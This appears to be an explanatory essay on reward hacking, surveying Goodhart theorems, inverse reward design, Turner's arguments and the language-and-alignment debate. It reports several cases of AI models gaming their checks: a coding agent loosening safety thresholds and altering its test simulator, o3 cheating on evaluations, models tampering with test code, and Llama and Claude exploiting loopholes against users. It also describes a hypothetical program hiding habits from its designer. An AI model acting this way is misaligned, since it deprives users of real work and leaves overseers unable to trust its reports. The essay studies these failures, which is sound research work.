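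The guide can give an *instruction*, such as "take the spotted red one", or a *description*, such as "green is worth 2". Which is better depends on the *horizon*, H, the number of patches in which the visitor will use the advice:

usefulness = (1 ÷ H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1 ÷ H) × average reward in later patches

For example, suppose a patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a spotted blue one (−1). The instruction to take the spotted red mushroom earns 1 point on this patch. It earns an average of 0.25 on later patches, because only a third of patches contain a spotted red mushroom and a visitor who takes the instruction literally has to guess on the rest. The description is about green mushrooms, so a visitor who hears it has to guess on this patch, which earns 0 on average. But about three-quarters of patches contain something green, so the description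 earns an average of 1.29 on later patches.

| Horizon | Usefulness of the instruction | Usefulness of the description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 patch | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 patches | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 4 patches | 0.44 | 0.96 |

A visitor can learn more from a message by asking what values would have led a helpful guide to choose it. After hearing "take the spotted red one", the visitor suspects that spots are good and uses this in patches with no spotted red mushroom. How far to generalise depends on the guide's horizon, which the visitor may not know. In the simulations, when the guide was thinking only of the current patch but the listener program assumed a longer horizon, the program did worse than one that took the words literally. Sumers and colleagues reduced this risk by having the program also estimate the horizon, since an instruction suggests a short horizon and a description suggests a long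 one.

*How to talk so AI will learn*, also from 2022, tested the idea with people. Ninety-nine participants each advised 28 tourists by choosing messages from drop-down menus. Some tourists would visit only the patch on the screen, and others would go on to one or three unknown patches. As the theory predicted, participants mostly gave instructions when there was one patch and descriptions when there were more. The researchers then gave the advice to several listener programs and measured how well each would choose in later patches. A program that knew all the values would average 1.75, and guessing would average 0.

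| How the program interpreted the advice | Average reward in later patches |
|---|---|
| Literally | 0.79 |
| Inferred the values, assuming a horizon of 1 | 0.83 |
| Inferred the values, assuming a horizon of 4 | 0.91 |
| Inferred the values, knowing the true horizon | 0.93 |
| Inferred both the values and the horizon | 0.94 |

The best program earned 19% more than the literal one from the same advice, mostly because it learned more from instructions. It also outperformed the program that knew the horizon by a small but statistically significant margin, because participants didn't follow the theory exactly. The theory also predicted that guides would exaggerate, for example by claiming that spots are worth 2, because this influences the tourist more strongly. Participants often gave the true value instead, although it was less effective. A listener that expected honesty could therefore have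 learned still more.

This is good evidence that inference helps a cooperative listener. But the menus gave every message a fixed meaning that the programs already knew, and each guide sent only one message per tourist. The researchers also built the programs to pursue whatever values they inferred, so the experiment assumed the listener's cooperation and tested only how well a listener understands a speaker.

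### The model of the speaker is also a proxy

Every inference in these examples relies on a model of the speaker, and the model can be wrong. If the child mistakenly thought that parents want the tablet on the table as often as they want the film to stop, the child would infer from the same sentence only a 33% chance that the film was over. Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that their own method also leads to false conclusions if its model of the speaker is wrong.

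Nobody can write down the right probabilities for everyday conversation, so developers have to train a model of what people mean and want, much as they train a reward model. If they then reward a system for satisfying the wishes this model infers, those inferred wishes become the new proxy, and the system will learn to produce whatever outcomes the model overrates. For example, the model may treat a customer's sincere press of the green button as proof that she got the coat she wanted. The greeter can then keep selling her coats that leak in November.

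Inverse reward design has an advantage over an ordinary reward model because it keeps a range of possible goals and avoids actions that would be bad under any of them. This works only if the range includes something close to the true goal. If the owner cares whether customers understood the greeter's advice, and the program's possible goals cover only openings and sales, caution won't lead it to her goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assumed that designers make random mistakes. Human raters share biases, such as a liking for long answers, and a program designed for random errors will treat a shared bias as something people really want.

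Asking the speaker can resolve some of the doubt. The child could ask, "Do you want me to stop watching?" But a tired parent may answer differently if the child asks, "You don't mind if I finish this, do you?" A system rewarded for satisfying the wishes it infers would have a reason to learn to ask leading questions like the second one.

### The child who understood

The child with the tablet probably understood what the parent meant. Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers, in a commentary published with *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that this distinguishes such cases from the proxy failures that John and colleagues describe. In a proxy failure, a regulator has a goal that is hard to convey and rewards a number instead. The parent's goal was easy to convey, and the child was not maximising a number.

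Their deeper objection is that every goal is hidden in this sense, because listeners always have to infer it from imperfect words. The people of Hanoi who were told to bring in rat tails probably understood that the officials wanted fewer rats. If the officials had said "kill all the rats", someone determined to misunderstand could have found a loophole in that too. Most machines only maximise a reward function, without inferring its purpose. On this view, engineers often fail because they infer the purpose automatically when they read the function, and so don't notice that they have conveyed a different goal.

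Ullman and Bridgers conclude that adding exceptions won't stop someone determined to misunderstand, because each exception can open another loophole. Appealing to common ground may work better, as when a parent asks "Can you do your homework?" and adds "You know what I mean" to rule out the answer "Yes, I can." They note that such an appeal would be useless with a machine that simply optimises a given function.

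John and his co-authors replied in *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* (Braganza, John and colleagues, 2024). They prefer to keep the term "proxy" for single numbers, because this connects proxy failure to the mathematics of optimisation in several fields. They agree that the Hanoi rat breeders knew what they were doing, and that people should emphasise common ground where it exists, but add that there may be none. Some jobs get done only because someone pays for them, and the payment then needs a measure.

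A language model can interpret its instructions as the child did, but whether it follows their meaning depends partly on which behaviour earned a higher reward during training.

### Understanding without a motive

To exploit a loophole on purpose, a person has to know what the speaker wants and notice that the words permit something else. A workshop version of *Loopholes* reports that children start doing this at around five or six. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (2021) surveyed 260 parents about 425 children and found the behaviour common and varied. It attributes loopholes to conflicting goals combined with pressure to cooperate. A child who doesn't want to obey but can't openly refuse may look for a way to follow the words without doing what the speaker wants.

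Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, put language models in a similar position. They told each model to keep as many objects as possible but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some" of them, such as some gold rings. When asked separately what the user meant, nearly all the models said "more than one" every time. But Llama-3.1-70B handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials, sometimes when it had 10,000. It gave away cheap objects no more freely than expensive ones, whereas a person would probably give away more paper clips than gold rings.

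In another test, a card game had an ambiguous scoring rule. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote out both interpretations and chose the one that gave it more points, although it could tell that its opponent would want it to score fewer. It exploited the ambiguity more than any other model in this test but still missed many opportunities. Other models, including several trained to reason at length, took little advantage of either kind of ambiguity.

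These models are old by current standards, and the researchers had supplied the conflicting goal themselves. A model that kept the rings was arguably obeying whoever wrote its standing instructions at the user's expense. The study therefore shows that a model can understand a request and still not honour it, but not that models develop rival goals by themselves.

Wei and colleagues' prosecutor models are closer evidence about rewards, since learning to recognise invented evidence barely changed how often they used forbidden tactics. A small calculation explains why better understanding may change so little. Suppose the child values the rest of the film at 1 point and values giving the parent what they want at w points. Let p be the child's confidence that the parent wants the film to stop. Switching the tablet off and putting it on the table satisfies either wish, so it is worth w. Watching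 it on the table is worth 1 + (1 − p)w. The child therefore stops only if

w > 1 ÷ p

When p is 0.90, the child stops watching only if w is more than about 1.1. If the child understood the parent perfectly, that threshold would fall only to 1. A child who cares half as much about the parent's wishes as about the film keeps watching in both cases, and one who doesn't care at all would keep watching however clearly the parent spoke.

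Grice saw a similar gap in his own theory. Two people can cooperate in repairing a car while each plans to drive off and leave the other stranded. He hoped to show that anyone who cares about the aims of conversation, such as exchanging information, has good reason to cooperate in it, but he wasn't certain he could. Even if he was right, the argument applies only to a speaker who already cares about those aims. A designer who wants a program to care about them also needs a reward that trains it to do so.

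## What the mathematics says about a proxy that cannot be gamed

Whether a safe reward of this kind can exist is partly a mathematical question, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal answer. It calls a proxy *hackable* if some policy has a higher average proxy score than another but a lower average true value. A proxy with no such pair of policies is unhackable, or non-gameable, even if it gives some policies equal scores.

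"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that when a system can follow any policy, including those that involve chance, and the true objective ranks some policies above others, only two kinds of proxy are unhackable. One gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless for training. The other ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, so a designer who had one would already have captured the objective.

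### Three answers and a coin toss

Suppose a customer asks the greeter program whether a coat is suitable for walking in the rain, and the program can give a useless answer (A), a fairly helpful one (B) or an excellent one (C).

| What the program does | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives A | 0 | 0 |
| Always gives B | 2 | 1 |
| Always gives C | 3 | 3 |
| Tosses a coin between A and C | 1.5 | 1.5 |

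The proxy ranks the three answers correctly, so a designer who tested it only on single answers would find nothing wrong. But switching from B to the coin toss raises the program's average proxy score from 1 to 1.5 and lowers the average true value from 2 to 1.5. More generally, if the program gives C with probability p and A otherwise, both averages are 3p, so switching from B is gaming whenever p is between one third and two thirds.

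The proxy ranks A, B and C correctly but gets the distances between them wrong. B is two thirds of the way from A to C in true value, but only one third of the way in proxy score. Reward models estimate such distances from how consistently people prefer one answer to another, not from how much better the answer is. Nearly everyone may prefer the version without a spelling mistake, even though the mistake makes little difference to the reader.

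If the program can reliably produce C, the harm is temporary, because more training leads to C, which is best on both measures. But the harm lasts if C is hard to produce. Suppose an ambitious explanation is excellent half the time and useless the other half, while B is a plain answer that always works. The proxy then favors the ambitious explanation over B, however long training continues.

### Why the theorem holds

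The proof depends on the fact that an average score is linear:

average score = sum of (how often the program does each thing × points for doing it)

In a longer task, "how often" becomes a count of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less, but the formula has the same form. We can therefore picture policies as points on a map and each reward function as an arrow pointing in the direction in which its average score rises fastest. Let **p** be the proxy's arrow and **t** the true objective's, both scaled to length 1, with an angle θ between them. Take a policy that gives every answer some of the time, so that its probabilities can shift slightly in any direction, and move it a short way along **p** − **t**:

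change in proxy score ∝ **p** · (**p** − **t**) = 1 − cos θ

change in true value ∝ **t** · (**p** − **t**) = cos θ − 1

Unless θ is zero, the proxy score can rise while the true value falls. If θ is zero, both averages rise in the same direction everywhere, so they rank all policies identically. A constant reward is an exception because its average does not rise in any direction.

In the coat example, the angle is about 22 degrees. Moving along **p** − **t** takes probability away from B and shares it equally between A and C, as the coin toss does. Shifting 10 percentage points this way raises the proxy score by 0.05 and lowers the true value by 0.05.

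Skalse and colleagues show that considering only policies with high proxy scores, or only nearly deterministic policies, doesn't help, since these can also shift slightly in every direction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a more general form of the theorem, which also covers a program with the right reward but a slightly wrong model of its surroundings. Replacing real listeners with simulated ones can therefore create the same problem even if the designer scores the outcome perfectly. The theorem does not apply to the log score used in next-word prediction, because that score doesn't give each answer a fixed number of points.

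### When only finitely many policies are available

A program that can follow only a limited number of policies cannot always make the small shift that the proof requires. Skalse and colleagues prove that in this case there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true objective. Their proof gradually changes the true reward into one that would reverse the order of two policies, and stops just before the reversal, when the two policies tie. The resulting proxy ranks equally two policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it does not reverse the order of any pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the missing condition that the policies must not all lie on one line on the map.

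If the proxy scores of A and C in the coat example stay at 0 and 3, what score could B have without making the proxy hackable?

| Policies available besides always A, always B and always C | Safe proxy scores for B |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 3 |
| The fair coin toss | 1.5 to 3 |
| Mixtures of A and C in steps of 10% | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| Mixtures of A and C in steps of 1% | 1.98 to 2.01 |
| Every mixture | Exactly 2 |

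A rough proxy is good enough when there are few policies, but the allowable error shrinks quickly as the number of policies grows. Even a deterministic language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can choose from about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. Designers also can't use the proof to build such a proxy in practice, because it starts with the true reward.

A reward that leaves out something of value can be hackable even when there are only a few possible policies. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot's owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. Rewarding only a clean attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Rewarding a clean attic and a clean bedroom is unhackable if the robot always or never cleans each room. If the robot can act randomly, this reward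 is also hackable, because cleaning the attic half the time and doing nothing else scores more than always cleaning the kitchen, but is worth half as much to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, perhaps too strict. Under it, a tiny or harmless reversal counts as much as a disaster. One harmless case is the possibility that a dishwashing robot could do more good by solving climate change. Laidlaw and colleagues compare with the starting policy instead, a test that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. Under that test, the coat proxy would count as safe for a program that can always produce C. If the program starts by giving each answer a third of the time, the true value rises from 1.67 to 3 when it switches to always producing C.

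### Where training turns the wrong way

Skalse's theorem shows that a harmful step exists, but training might never take it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, by Karwowski and colleagues, describes the route that training tends to follow. On the map, the possible policies form a shape with flat walls. With three possible answers, the shape is a triangle with one answer at each corner. Training moves the policy in the direction of the proxy's arrow until it reaches a wall, where the probability of some behaviour has fallen to zero. The policy then moves along the wall in whichever direction still raises the proxy score.

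Suppose a different proxy swaps the scores of the two best answers, giving A, B and C 0, 3 and 2 instead of their true values of 0, 2 and 3.

| Stage of training | A | B | C | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Reaches the wall | 0% | 60% | 40% | 2.60 | 2.40 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.00 | 2.00 |

A is the worst answer on both measures, so training first removes A and people benefit. After that, the program can raise its proxy score only by replacing C with B. Early improvement is poor evidence that a proxy is safe, because the early gains come from removing behaviour that both measures score badly, and any later gains must come from cases where the measures disagree.

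If the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, training on the proxy always improves the true reward at first, as long as training starts away from the boundaries of the feasible region. Each new boundary turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so a harmful turn becomes more likely as training continues. A harmful turn is less likely when the angle is small.

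Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, using randomly generated rewards and proxies at various distances from them. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. That rate depends on how they generated the rewards, so we can't use it to estimate how often the same thing happens with language models. The simple shape of the curve may be more general. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, when a single setting controls how strongly a system optimises the proxy, the true reward changes direction at most once as that setting increases.

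### Stopping before the turn

A designer who can't measure the true value can't see the turn, but she may be able to set a limit on how wrong the proxy is. Karwowski and colleagues prove that she avoids any fall in true reward if she stops training when

rise in proxy score ÷ distance moved on the map < sin θ × length of the proxy's arrow

where θ is now the largest angle she thinks possible. In both coat examples, the unscaled arrow is 2.16 long. If she allows for an angle of up to 45 degrees, she should stop when the proxy score rises by less than 1.53 per unit of distance. It rises by 2.16 on the first stretch in both examples. Along the wall, it rises by 0.71 with the swapped proxy and by 1.41 with the original one, so she stops at the wall in both cases.

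| Proxy scores for A, B and C | True value if she stops at the wall | True value if she trains to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 2 | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 2.75 | 3.00 |

She can't tell whether stopping will avoid a loss or give up a gain. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the stopping rule prevented every fall but gave up, on average, between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of the simulated world.

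The guarantee also fails if the real angle is larger than she thought. The paper suggests estimating the angle with a more expensive evaluation, such as expert judgement, which is reasonable for tasks that experts can judge reliably. But for communication, expert judgement is another proxy, and the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments accepted many more wrong answers after the models had been trained for approval.

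### How much a designer would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a system capable enough to find the best policy for any proxy it receives. They study objectives that score outcomes, unlike imitation, which scores actions. In one example, a coding agent runs software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes.

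They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot pursuing a random goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, and the result would probably be worth almost nothing to people. They call a result catastrophic if its value is below some threshold V, set between these two levels. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true objective:

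bits needed ≥ (1 ÷ p) × [V log₂(V ÷ u) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V) ÷ (1 − u))]

Here u is roughly the value of the result when a capable system pursues an unrelated goal. The term in square brackets is a KL divergence, and it grows with the amount of information needed to identify a safe outcome. The quantity p is the best chance that the system could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the circumstances it might face. A small p raises the total because a safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to provide about 1 ÷ p alternatives.

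Suppose V is 0.5 and both u and p are one in a million. The bracket is then about 9 bits and the total about 9 million bits, or 1.1 megabytes, which is less than many photographs. But for Marklund and colleagues' coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of alternatives. Their conclusion that a safe proxy would take a prohibitive amount of information depends on these guesses as well as on the theorem.

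The theorem also assumes that the designer learns nothing about one outcome's value from the value of another. But in language, a true answer and its paraphrase are usually worth about the same. A second version of the theorem lets similar outcomes share a value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of alternatives could stay just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This version still treats different groups of outcomes as unrelated. A language model also starts with an enormous amount of human text, much of which carries information about what people value. The bound is therefore a better argument against short, hand-written objectives than against everything a developer might train on.

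The same paper proves that a poor proxy can be useful to a system of limited ability. However few bits of information the designer supplies, some proxy, optimised to the right strength, beats the best policy chosen without that information, as long as some of the policies that looked equally good beforehand turn out better than others. Under a KL penalty, even a slightly informative proxy can shift the system towards the better policies without letting it reach the strange outcomes where the proxy is badly wrong. The paper calls this *Goldilocks' Law*. It shows that a good amount of optimisation exists, but a designer still has to find it, and a stricter limit on optimisation also makes the system less useful.

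The results cover only proxies that the designer fixes before the system learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues think updating the proxy as the system works could help, which fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that fresh comparisons reduced over-optimisation.

### Means mistaken for ends

A small error in a proxy can also be much more harmful if it is in a particular direction. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2026), the same three researchers study rewards that give points for steps towards a goal as well as for the goal itself. They describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion, such as handwashing, for a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward model trained on therapists' choices may learn to reward the one-minute exercise.

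These figures are invented. The exercise takes one unpleasant week, worth −1 to the patient. The cure takes another week and is worth 20. The therapist program then waits 18 weeks for its next patient. The reward model scores the cure correctly but scores the week of exercise as 2 instead of −1.

| What the program does | True value per week | Proxy score per week |
|---|---|---|
| Cures each patient and waits for the next | 0.95 | 1.10 |
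| Repeats the one-minute exercise for ever | −1.00 | 2.00 |

An error of 3 points on a step towards a 20-point goal is enough to prevent every cure. According to Marklund and colleagues, this can happen when the program can reach the valuable state only occasionally but can return any number of times to a state that is promising but unpleasant in itself. In their simplest example, they prove that even a slight confusion of means with ends leads to the worst possible policy if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach again.

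The error arises easily when people compare short extracts of behaviour. They tend to prefer the extract that seems likely to lead to a good outcome, while the usual training formula assumes that they are judging only what happened in the extract. When each extract shows a single step, the learned reward measures only how good the future looks after that step. Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a program trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed at the top indefinitely.

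A small angle between the proxy and the true objective doesn't rule out gaming. When a program can reach its goal only rarely, the solid of possible policies is almost flat, and a slight change in the proxy's direction can make the opposite corner score highest. A chatbot rewarded for each reply has less opportunity to stall than one rewarded over months of conversation. A company that noticed the therapist stalling would correct it, but the next step in the treatment might then need its own correction.

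### Can training find the loophole?

None of these theorems shows that a real training run will find the harmful policy. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that a reward strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, and that the trained program need not have the reward as a goal or even represent it. Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of recognising and binning rubbish. If the robot later learns what the button does, it still has no reason to press it, because training has never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses.

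Mathematicians have proved that some learning methods always find the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume that the program tries everything. Turner argues that such a method would force a person to travel across the world to take cocaine, whereas real people can avoid the drug and never learn how rewarding it is. Turner therefore advises designers to stop looking for an objective that would be safe to maximise, since training won't produce a maximiser, and to think about which habits each reward will strengthen.

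In the shop example, walking in and out took over the greeter program's behavior within three rounds because the program already did it 1% of the time. If the initial probability had been zero, multiplying it by 300 openings would have left it at zero. If it had been one in a trillion, a training run with a million attempts would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of including it even once. Skalse and colleagues likewise write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

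How much this protects a language model depends on the model's initial behaviours. Turner's essay covers methods in which a program learns directly from rewards for its own attempts, but does not analyse programs that begin as pretrained language models. The training text of such a model describes cheating in exams, flattering customers and altering records, so few human tricks have an initial probability near zero.

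### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Recent models have found many loopholes. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, which tests AI models, describes how it found cheating by OpenAI's o3. For one set of tasks, its staff inspected runs with suspiciously high scores. They then read every run on the three kinds of task where they had found cheating, and discovered many more attempts. Most of these had not shown up in the scores because the cheating had failed.

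Reinforcement learning seems to be part of the cause. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a related model trained further by reinforcement learning, on identical tool-use tasks. The exploitation rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that calls the comparison suggestive because it covers only one family of models. The essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* notes that nearly all the examples it collected came from models with extensive reinforcement learning. It suggests that this training may teach general habits, such as persistence and a willingness to try unlikely solutions, that also help models find loopholes.

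But models can game a proxy without training on the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models scored well on the visible reward but badly on hidden safety goals in simple test worlds, before any training in those worlds. Reinforcement learning did not correct this.

The loopholes can also be purely verbal. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The model rarely wrote this way before training, but training reinforced the style. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero and the answers became no more correct.

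Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and the models trained with it mentioned them more often. OpenAI used some of these models' output to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT came to mention creatures excessively. This fits Turner's account well, because we can explain the case as training strengthening a habit that happened to score well, without assuming that the models wanted reward.

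Turner makes a similar distinction in a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. It argues that the recent cases show models exploiting badly specified tasks, which the original essay had not denied, but not pursuing reward for its own sake. A LessWrong commenter partly disagrees. The commenter doubts that o3 would seize control of its own reward, but thinks it does try to solve "the task", meaning something closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. For example, tampering with the code that tests an answer can count as solving the task. If that tendency grows, it could make reinforcement learning unsafe for much the same reasons as a real desire for reward would.

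Turner's argument is a convincing account of what reward does to a program, but a much weaker reason to trust a hackable proxy, because a model can exploit one without having reward as its goal. Training may well never find the strangest policies that the theorems allow, including the freak answers that Kwa and colleagues worried about. The more likely danger is a trick that a model already tries occasionally. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict the first training step at which at least half of the sampled attempts use such a trick. It uses a few earlier training runs to estimate how rewards strengthen or suppress different categories of behaviour. A developer could use this forecast to stop training in time, but only if someone has already thought of the trick and given it a category.

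## Arguments from the nature of language

The theorems about hackable proxies apply equally to cleaning robots and chatbots. Some writers think it is especially hard to design a reward function for conversation, because of the nature of language and how people use it. If they are right, designers may never find a good proxy for communication, however much they improve their training methods.

### Can mathematics describe a conversation?

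Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the most sweeping case in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*. They argue that no mathematical model can capture human dialogue, and that a computer can only run what people can model mathematically. They conclude that computers will never converse as people do. Because they think general intelligence requires the ability to converse, they also conclude that machines can't have it.

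Landgrebe and Smith base their case on how much of a conversation is missing from its words. People talk to get something done, and each reply can change what they want to get done. They also leave a great deal unsaid. One of the paper's examples is "The salmon caught the smelt because it was quick", followed by "But the otter caught it because it was slow." A reader has to know something about the three animals to work out that the salmon is quick in the first sentence and slow in the second. Landgrebe and Smith add that dialogue varies as much as human culture does, so nobody could collect enough examples to train a machine. Recordings also leave out how people interpreted what was said.

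Landgrebe and Smith imagine a conversation between Mary and Jack. In the seventh round, Mary says something that depends on a remark from the third. Her statement reminds Jack of an experience she knows nothing about, and he answers with that in mind. His answer makes sense to him but surprises her. Many standard models of processes over time assume the Markov property, which means that the next step depends only on the current one. Jack's answer breaks this assumption, and Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no formula can relate a reply to what came before it.

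Language models avoid part of this difficulty because they can use the whole conversation so far, including the third round. They have no access to Jack's private memory, but neither does Mary, and she can still keep talking to him. A good conversation partner only has to respond sensibly to Jack's answer, not predict it.

Experiments have since provided evidence against the claim that machines can't converse. In a Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a program and decides which is the person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran one in 2025 with five-minute text conversations. When they instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

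A short text chat doesn't meet Landgrebe and Smith's stricter standard. They wanted spoken conversations of any length, in which the machine could see the other person and that person didn't have to make any special effort. But they also predicted that most people would quickly sense something abnormal about a machine, and Jones and Bergen's judges mostly did not. *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader's review of their later book, had already cited language models as the strongest evidence against them. The book's second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, keeps the same core argument.

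### What a reward for conversation would have to measure

The paper's other claim, that conversation has no score to train on, could be true even if machines converse well. Landgrebe and Smith say that reinforcement learning works when a task is short, repeatable and easy for a machine to score at each step. A program that clears debris, for example, can count the pieces it has removed. They don't think a machine could learn the right score for conversation by observing people, because too few patterns of conversation recur often enough to learn from.

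Reward models have since provided an automatic score, but it only predicts what people will prefer. Landgrebe and Smith may still be right that nobody can define a score for good conversation itself.

Passing a Turing test does not settle this, because the test is another proxy. A perfect imitation of a person would win half the time, so a program that wins 73% of the time is better than real people at showing whatever the judges look for in a person. A program trained on this score might learn to make typing mistakes or pretend not to know things, which would not help someone who wanted advice about a coat.

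Hidden goals also occur outside language. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives examples such as judging education by test scores and health by step counts. A conversation can also change the goal while it is going on, which seems more distinctive. Suppose a customer asks the greeter for the cheapest coat in the shop. He learns that she is going sailing and explains why a cheap coat would be dangerous at sea, and she buys an expensive one. He succeeded if judged by what she wanted when she left, but not by what she wanted when she came in.

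If the owner scores the greeter on the customer's original wish, she penalises good advice, but if she scores him on the final wish, she rewards him for talking people into wanting whatever he has to sell. Asking for the rating after the sailing trip would help here, but a conversation about politics or a marriage may also change the standard the person later uses to judge the advice.

This is still a difference of degree. Neth cites the philosopher Nguyen, who calls it *value capture* when a simple measure distorts what people care about. Someone who starts counting steps to get healthier may end up caring mainly about the count. Unlike a chatbot, though, a pedometer can't adapt its message to each wearer.

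### Unequal information

In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, LaCroix (2024) draws a different lesson from the importance of language. The paper gives two arguments that robust alignment requires language. The first starts from what economists call the *principal-agent problem*, which can arise when one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent). In the shop, the owner is the principal and the greeter is the agent.

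In the standard economic model, an owner who knew everything the greeter knew and did could write a contract that made him act as she wished, even if he cared nothing for her customers. Conflicting interests therefore cause trouble only when information is unequal. The greeter may know that a coat leaks when the owner does not. He may walk in and out of the door while she isn't looking. Or both may know what he promised a customer but be unable to prove it to a court.

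Unequal information can cause failure even when interests don't conflict. In one of LaCroix's examples, one player chooses a number and the other has to guess it, and both are paid only if the guess is right. If the number is between 1 and 100, the second player will usually guess wrong.

This fits Goodhart's law well, because a designer who could observe the true objective would not need a proxy. However, the argument shows only that the two sides need some way to exchange information, and in the guessing game a row of lights would be enough. LaCroix argues that complicated goals require language because people can combine words to describe what they want as precisely as necessary.

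In the second argument, LaCroix compares today's reward functions with the hand-written rules of early AI. Those rules failed because programmers could not foresee every situation. Machine learning lets a program learn how to behave, but its designers still fix the objective in advance, and LaCroix considers fixed objectives brittle for much the same reason. A program could instead infer people's goals by watching what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. But many goals can explain the same behaviour, and people's values change. Asking people what they want is usually faster, and when the stakes are high there may be no time to watch them.

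The comparison is weaker for reward models, which developers train on human choices and can update with new ones. These updates are already a simple, very narrow form of communication. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information, so a person can't use it to explain, as they could in a sentence, that the first answer was accurate but too blunt for someone who had just lost a job.

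LaCroix stresses that language is necessary for alignment but not sufficient. The greeter already speaks well, but when his interests conflict with the customer's, he can use language to keep their information unequal, as he does when he mentions the trawler crews. The economic argument has the same gap, because it explains why the owner needs to know what the greeter knows but not why he would tell her.

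### A circle in the training

Some researchers suspect that language is *AI-complete*, meaning that mastering it is as hard as building general human-level AI. LaCroix concludes that, if they are right, aligning a sufficiently complex system may be impossible. This is presumably because a developer would have to build the system before having the means to align it.

A narrower version of this circular problem affects any program that learns to converse through rewards. The reward is a proxy, so it will sometimes favour bad answers. To find and correct these mistakes, the designer has to tell the program what she meant and get honest reports from it. But the program learned how to respond to her and what to report partly from the same faulty reward.

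The circularity is only partial, because a language model gets most of its grasp of language from predicting human text, before anyone rewards its answers. LaCroix doubts that current models understand language, but accepts that a purely functional understanding might be enough for some of these problems. Many models already have much of that functional understanding, as Choi and colleagues' experiment with the gold rings showed. The circularity is greater for honesty, which depends more on what the reward has encouraged.

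Suppose a faulty reward has given a program 100 bad habits. When the designer asks about them, the program describes 80 accurately. It has learned to deny the other 20 because users gave it lower ratings whenever it admitted to them. The designer fixes the 80 and asks again, but the program still denies the other 20. More conversation won't reveal them, so she needs evidence that doesn't depend on the program's own account, such as customers returning leaky coats.

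### If there is no single true objective

All of this assumes that the proxy stands in for a definite target, which is open to doubt. People have no explicit formula for good conversation, so an observer trying to work out what a person values has to decide which of her actions and remarks to count, what to do when she says different things on different days, and how to extend her views to situations she has never faced. Different decisions lead to different answers, and there may be no fact about her that makes one of them correct. In that case, the meaning of "gaming" is unclear, since the usual definition refers to a true objective.

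The practical problem remains even if the existence of a true objective is in doubt. The designer's task is harder without one, because she has to choose between interpretations of what people want as well as worry about measurement.

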